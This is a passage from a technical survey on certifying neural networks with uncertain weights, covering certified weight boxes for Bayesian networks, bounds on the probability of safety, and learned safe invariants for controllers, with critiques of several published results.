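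BFAVerifier also covers only faults in stored parameters. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) examines flips elsewhere in the hardware and finds that the accumulator, where the processor adds up a neuron's weighted inputs, is much more vulnerable than other components. An accumulator can hold much larger numbers than a weight, so its highest bits represent far larger values.

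The same constraints could cover many of these faults. Flipping an accumulator bit worth 2ʲ changes the sum by plus or minus 2ʲ. Unless the sum overflows, this has the same effect as changing the neuron's bias by that amount. One could therefore extend each bias's list of faulty values to include two for every accumulator bit.

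## Certified weight ranges for Bayesian networks and controllers

A Bayesian neural network draws new weights from its posterior distribution for each run, so its weights vary by design rather than through bit flips or programming errors. If different draws give very different outputs for the same input, the prediction for that input is uncertain, which is useful to know in medicine or robotics. Variational inference, a common training method, usually gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution.

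### Why Gaussian weights need a limit

Suppose the four weights of the small network from the earlier sections are independent Gaussians, with their nominal values as means and a standard deviation of 0.05. A Gaussian can take any value, so some draws give an output above 1.6, or any other threshold. The chance of exceeding 1.6 is only a few in a million, but it is still false that every network drawn from this distribution is safe. Almost any such claim about a network with Gaussian weights is false for the same reason, so Lechner and colleagues describe Bayesian networks as usually unsafe by default.

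Small probabilities add up in a controller that draws new weights at every step. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe action and the controller acted ten times a second, the chance of at least one unsafe action within a day would be 58%.

Lechner and colleagues solve this by certifying a weight box around the means and rejecting every draw outside it. We already know that no network whose weights are all within 0.1 (here, two standard deviations) of the small network's nominal weights outputs more than 1.5. If a program redraws all four weights whenever any of them falls outside this box, every network it returns is safe. About 83% of draws pass.

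The proof then covers the truncated distribution, not the one training produced. Cutting a Gaussian off at two standard deviations reduces its spread by 12%, which may be acceptable. Cutting it off at half a standard deviation reduces the spread by 72% and removes most of the uncertainty the network was supposed to express. The developer should therefore retest the network's accuracy and uncertainty estimates after truncation.

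### How little probability a box holds

A Gaussian weight has a 95.45% chance of being within two standard deviations of its mean. For n independent weights, the chance that all of them fall within that range is 0.9545ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. The last row below uses the digit classifier whose parameters we counted earlier.

| Independent weights | All within 2 standard deviations | All within 3 | Half-width of a box that holds half the probability |
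|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 99% | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 100 | 0.95% | 76% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 6 in 10²¹ | 6.7% | 3.4 |
| 89,610 | Less than 10⁻¹⁸¹² | Less than 10⁻¹⁰⁵ | 4.5 |

With 1,000 weights, a program that draws complete weight vectors would need about 1.7 × 10²⁰ attempts to hit the box of two standard deviations. Fortunately, it can draw the weights one at a time. The weights are independent and the box limits each one separately, so the distribution inside the box is a product of independent Gaussians, each cut off at the ends of its own interval. The program can therefore redraw a single weight whenever that weight falls outside its interval, and keep all the others. This takes about 1,048 draws for 1,000 weights and gives exactly the same distribution as rejecting whole vectors. (If the posterior makes the weights depend on each other, the shortcut is not valid, because the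 value of one weight affects which values are likely for the rest.)

The box's tiny probability does not prevent us from running a truncated network, but it is a serious obstacle to proving that a network drawn from the original distribution is probably safe.

### Adding up certified boxes

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti et al., 2020) defines the probability of safety as the chance that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output for every allowed input. This equals the total probability of the safe weight vectors. Finding all of them is infeasible, but the total probability of any non-overlapping boxes of safe weight vectors is a lower bound on the probability of safety. If the weights are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each weight lies in its interval.

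To find safe boxes, Wicker and colleagues draw a weight vector from the posterior and put a box of fixed size around it. They use interval propagation or linear bounds to check that every network in the box is safe for every allowed input. They repeat this with new draws and keep the boxes that pass.

For the small network with a threshold of 1.6, the exact safe radius is just under 0.12, or 2.4 standard deviations. A single box of that size holds 93.6% of the probability, but the true probability of safety is above 99.999%, because the box leaves out many safe networks, such as those in which one weight is far from its mean in a harmless direction.

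With 1,000 weights, a box with a half-width of two standard deviations contains at most 6 × 10⁻²¹ of the probability, wherever it is centred. Even with a billion such boxes, the proven lower bound on the probability of safety would be less than one in a hundred billion. Widening the boxes slightly helps far more than adding new ones. Increasing the half-width of a single box from 3 to 3.4 standard deviations raises its share of the probability from 7% to 51%, provided the verifier can still prove the wider box safe.

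The first algorithm in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) starts with a small box around each sampled set of weights and enlarges it step by step until the linear bounds can no longer prove it safe. The second algorithm also computes how the output changes with each weight, and extends the box further in directions that make the output safer or leave it unchanged.

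They prove that growing boxes never give a worse bound than fixed boxes around the same draws. They say a similar proof works for the gradient-guided version, but it does not, because the first gradient-guided box is larger than the fixed one and can fail a check that the fixed one would pass. In their experiments, however, the gradient-guided version never had a lower average than either alternative when each method was allowed the same number of verifier calls per image.

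| Network | Largest change to each input | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Gradient-guided boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 neurons | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| Digits, 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

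The percentages are average lower bounds on the probability of safety. For a similar network with one layer of 256 neurons, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. An average of 50% therefore mostly means that the bound was close to 100% for half the images and close to 0% for the other half. A small change in the shape of a box can determine which result an image gets. On one photograph, gradient guidance raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%.

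Most of the digit networks also have very little uncertainty in their weights. The standard deviations are about 0.00001, so a box that extends five standard deviations each way has a radius of only 0.00005. The network with two layers of 50 has standard deviations of about 0.001. Only the fully connected layers of the convolutional network are Bayesian, which avoids the problem of shared uncertain weights.

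### Two overestimates

The column for fixed boxes differs from the results published in 2020 because Batten and colleagues found a mistake in the original code. Suppose there are two weights and two safe boxes. In one box, both weights are between zero and one standard deviation above their means, and in the other, both are between zero and one below. Each box has probability 0.341² = 0.117, so the correct total is 0.233. The code merged the intervals for each weight and then multiplied, which gives 0.683² = 0.466. This includes networks with one weight above its mean and the other below, which the verifier never checked. With 100 weights, the same mistake would make the total 2⁹⁹ times too large.

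The method is correct, but the mistake affects what it can do in practice. Wicker and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they could compute non-trivial bounds for networks with millions of weights. After the correction, their network with two layers of 1,024 neurons and about 1.9 million parameters gets a bound of 0.0%.

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, add to the method an upper bound on the probability that a drawn network is safe. They search for an input that a drawn network gets wrong, then check whether every network in a box of weights around that draw also gets it wrong. Subtracting the total probability of these unsafe boxes from 1 gives the upper bound. If boxes overlap, they correct the total with Bonferroni's inequalities. Adding the boxes' probabilities and subtracting the probability of each pair's overlap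 gives a lower bound on the combined probability. These overlaps are easy to compute because the overlap of two boxes is also a box.

Their main results for aircraft collision avoidance look much too high. They divide the possible inputs into 1.8 million regions and report a probability of safety above 98% for 74% of them, using five boxes per region with a half-width of 2.5 standard deviations. Their own formula cannot give this result. Each network has 125 hidden neurons and five outputs, and the 625 weights connecting them alone limit each box to 0.04% of the probability, so five boxes can contain at most 0.2%. The regions reported as unsafe have the same problem, since their unsafe boxes would need to contain more than 95%.

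Storing the posterior as a finite list of weight vectors, as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does, avoids this difficulty. Each vector has a known probability, so a box can shrink to a single vector and still keep that vector's probability. Ordinary verification of each network over its inputs then gives the probability of safety for the list, although the list only approximates the true posterior.

Another option is to accept a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) draws networks from the posterior, analyses each one with methods for fixed weights and estimates the share that are robust. If 4,603 independent draws all pass an exact check, one can be 99% confident that at least 99.9% of draws are safe, however many weights the network has. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) uses a similar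 argument to estimate the range of a network's outputs. Such a guarantee may be enough for a single prediction, but it is weak for a controller that draws new weights millions of times.

### Safety over unlimited time

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses an action that changes the state. Even if no single action looks dangerous, the system can slowly drift towards failure.

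Suppose a state x moves 20% further from zero at each step unless a controller with a single weight w corrects it:

next x = 1.2x − wx.

The state x starts between −0.6 and 0.6, and the system fails if x reaches −1.2 or 1.2. With w = 0.5, x shrinks by 30% per step. With w = 0.19, it grows by 1% per step, so a system that starts at 0.6 fails after 70 steps, and a 50-step simulation would end before the failure.

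Some verifiers compute the set of all states that the system can reach after each step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, explains that such tools only work for a limited number of steps because their approximation errors build up.

Lechner and colleagues avoid following the system through time. They look for a safe invariant, which is a set of states that meets three conditions:

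- It contains every initial state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, every network in the weight box leads to a next state that is also in the set.

A system that starts in such a set never leaves it, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In the example, if w is between 0.2 and 0.8, the next state is between 0.4 and 1 times the current one, so the interval from −1 to 1 is a safe invariant.

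### One step at a time

To check the third condition, a verifier looks for a counterexample: a state x inside the set, an action u that some network in the weight box produces from x, and a next state x′ outside the set. The constraints on u come from weight elimination but leave out the original conditions on inputs and outputs.

These constraints describe a single time step, so each of the controller's weights appears only once and weight elimination is exact. If they covered ten steps, each weight would appear ten times, as in a recurrent network.

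The proof allows the weights to change between steps, as long as they stay in the box, so it covers a Bayesian controller that draws new weights for every action. It also covers a controller whose weights are unknown but fixed, since the weights don't have to change.

For fixed weights, however, the third condition can be stricter than necessary. For example, a system might start in state A and have two permitted controllers. The first moves the system from A to B and back. The second keeps it in A, but would move it from B to an unsafe state. Either controller is safe alone, but switching from the first to the second in state B causes a failure, so no safe invariant covers both. If the weights are fixed, one can divide the weight box into smaller boxes and look for a separate invariant for each. The true weights lie in one of these boxes, and the invariant for that box is enough to prove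 safety.

### Learning an invariant

In the example, the invariant was easy to guess, but for most systems it has a complicated shape. Lechner and colleagues represent it with a second neural network g, which has fixed weights. The invariant is the set of states x for which g(x) is at least 0. They find g by running two programs, a learner and a verifier, in a loop.

The learner first trains g on sample states, labelling initial states as inside the set and unsafe states as outside. It can also use random states from elsewhere, labelled by whether a simulation from each one reached an unsafe state. The authors call this bootstrapping. The simulations don't have to be reliable, because they only help the learner make a better first guess.

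The verifier then checks the three conditions exactly. For the third, it encodes g twice, once for x and once for x′. The two copies don't cause the problem of shared weights, because the weights of g are constants. The verifier maximises g(x) − g(x′), so it finds the worst counterexample rather than just any one.

If any check fails, the learner adds the counterexample to its data and trains g again. An initial or unsafe state that g misclassifies is added with its correct label. A pair (x, x′) that breaks the third condition has no obvious labels, because either removing x from the set or adding x′ to it would fix the violation. The training penalty for such a pair is therefore a product of two terms, one for each repair, and making either repair reduces the penalty to zero.

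When all three checks find no counterexample, the family of controllers is safe, regardless of how g was obtained. If time runs out first, the printed algorithm returns "Unsafe", which is misleading because the counterexamples only show that particular candidate sets were not invariants. The system may still be safe, with an invariant that the learner did not find or that g is too small to represent. The method is therefore sound but not complete, even though each check is exact. Lechner and colleagues list finding a way to prove a weight box unsafe as future work.

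### What the experiments proved

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems:

- An unstable linear system with two state variables, both of which start between −0.6 and 0.6 and must stay between −1.2 and 1.2.
- An inverted pendulum, which starts within 30 degrees of upright and must not lean further than about 52 degrees or move too fast.
- A collision avoidance task in which an agent moves sideways to dodge an approaching intruder. (The printed set of unsafe states overlaps the initial states, which would make a proof impossible, so it is probably a misprint.)

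For each system, they trained one controller with only a Bayesian output layer and one with all layers Bayesian. The table shows the largest radius they proved safe with bootstrapping, as a multiple of each weight's standard deviation. The last column shows the share of the original posterior inside the box, if the biases are Bayesian too.

| System | Bayesian layers | Uncertain parameters | Radius proved safe | Time in seconds | Share of posterior |
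|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear | Output | 17 | 2 | 760 | 45% |
| Unstable linear | All | 65 | 0.5 | 96 | 8 in 10²⁸ |
| Pendulum | Output | 17 | 2 | 40 | 45% |
| Pendulum | All | 65 | 1.5 | 877 | 0.009% |
| Collision avoidance | Output | 51 | 2 | 154 | 9% |
| Collision avoidance | All | 115 | 1.5 | 225 | 7 in 10⁸ |

Truncating at 1.5 or 2 standard deviations keeps 74% or 88% of each weight's spread, respectively, so most of these controllers remain properly Bayesian. The result in the second row is much weaker because only 28% of the spread remains. Lechner and colleagues tried only a few radii for each controller, so the true limits may be higher.

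Without retraining on counterexamples, the first guess was a valid invariant in only one of the six cases, the linear system with all layers uncertain, and then only for a radius of 0.2. Bootstrapping raised the certified radius for the pendulum with all layers uncertain from 0.2 to 1.5 and cut the time from 1,729 to 877 seconds. For collision avoidance, the search found no invariant without bootstrapping.

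The results show that the method can handle unstable systems and, with collision avoidance, a task in which the system doesn't settle into one final state. They give little evidence of how it would scale, because the controllers have only 16 hidden neurons each. The network g has 12 or 32 hidden neurons and appears twice, so the solver handled 40 or 80 ReLUs, plus a few more 0/1 variables for input signs and for the system itself. A controller that works from camera images would have thousands of ReLUs. Its inputs would also be hard to include in the proof, which would need a model of what the camera sees in each state.

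The proofs also assume that the model of the system is exact and free of random disturbances. The pendulum model approximates the sine function in its gravity term with straight lines. To cover a real pendulum, the constraints would have to include the model's error as another unknown, bounded by its largest possible value.

Lechner and colleagues also suggest using certified boxes during training. A robot that learns by trial and error could try only controllers from the certified box, to explore without risking an accident. After each update, the training program would move the mean weights back into the box and certify a new box around them. They give an algorithm for this but no experiments.

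### Ways to reach larger controllers

One promising approach is to separate the proof about the physical system from the proof about the network. *Vancomycert* describes one such method, VerSAILLE, which starts from a control envelope. This is a set of rules about which actions are allowed in each state, with a proof that any controller that follows them keeps the system safe forever. To prove a particular network safe, one only needs an ordinary input check that it never breaks the rules. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance.

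The same idea should work for a weight box. If every network in the box follows the rules, they are all safe for unlimited time, with no need to learn an invariant. The constraint system from the earlier sections can check directly whether they all follow the rules, and the faster methods can do so when the network is too large for an exact solver.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) separates the two proofs with an error margin instead. It starts from a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the system and tolerates limited errors in its actions. A neural network can safely replace this controller if its actions never differ from the controller's by more than this margin. The margin could also cover errors in the weights, if one can bound their effect on the network's actions.

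*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN, the winner of the verification contest, to certify one controller for a whole range of physical systems. Even before any further training, it certified a region of states 7.6 times as large as an older method based on matrix inequalities did. The controller's weights are fixed, but the result still covers one kind of weight error, because a system that responds 10% more strongly to every action behaves just like the original system with a controller whose output weights and biases are all 10% larger.

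Other work keeps the uncertainty probabilistic. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses a Bayesian neural network as a learned model of the physical system, not as the controller. The method computes a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches a target without entering an unsafe state, then searches for a controller that maximizes this bound.

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) bounds the probability that a system stays safe forever when its controller has noisy sensors. It uses a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B's initial value. For instance, if B starts at 0.01, the system stays safe forever with a probability of at least 99%.

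In principle, one could apply this to a Bayesian controller by averaging over both its random weights and the sensor noise, without truncating either. But if untruncated weights leave even a tiny fixed chance of failure at every step, the controller will eventually fail, and no function B can prove otherwise. Such a controller would need truncated weights, or a system in which extreme actions do no harm, for example because the motor's force is limited.
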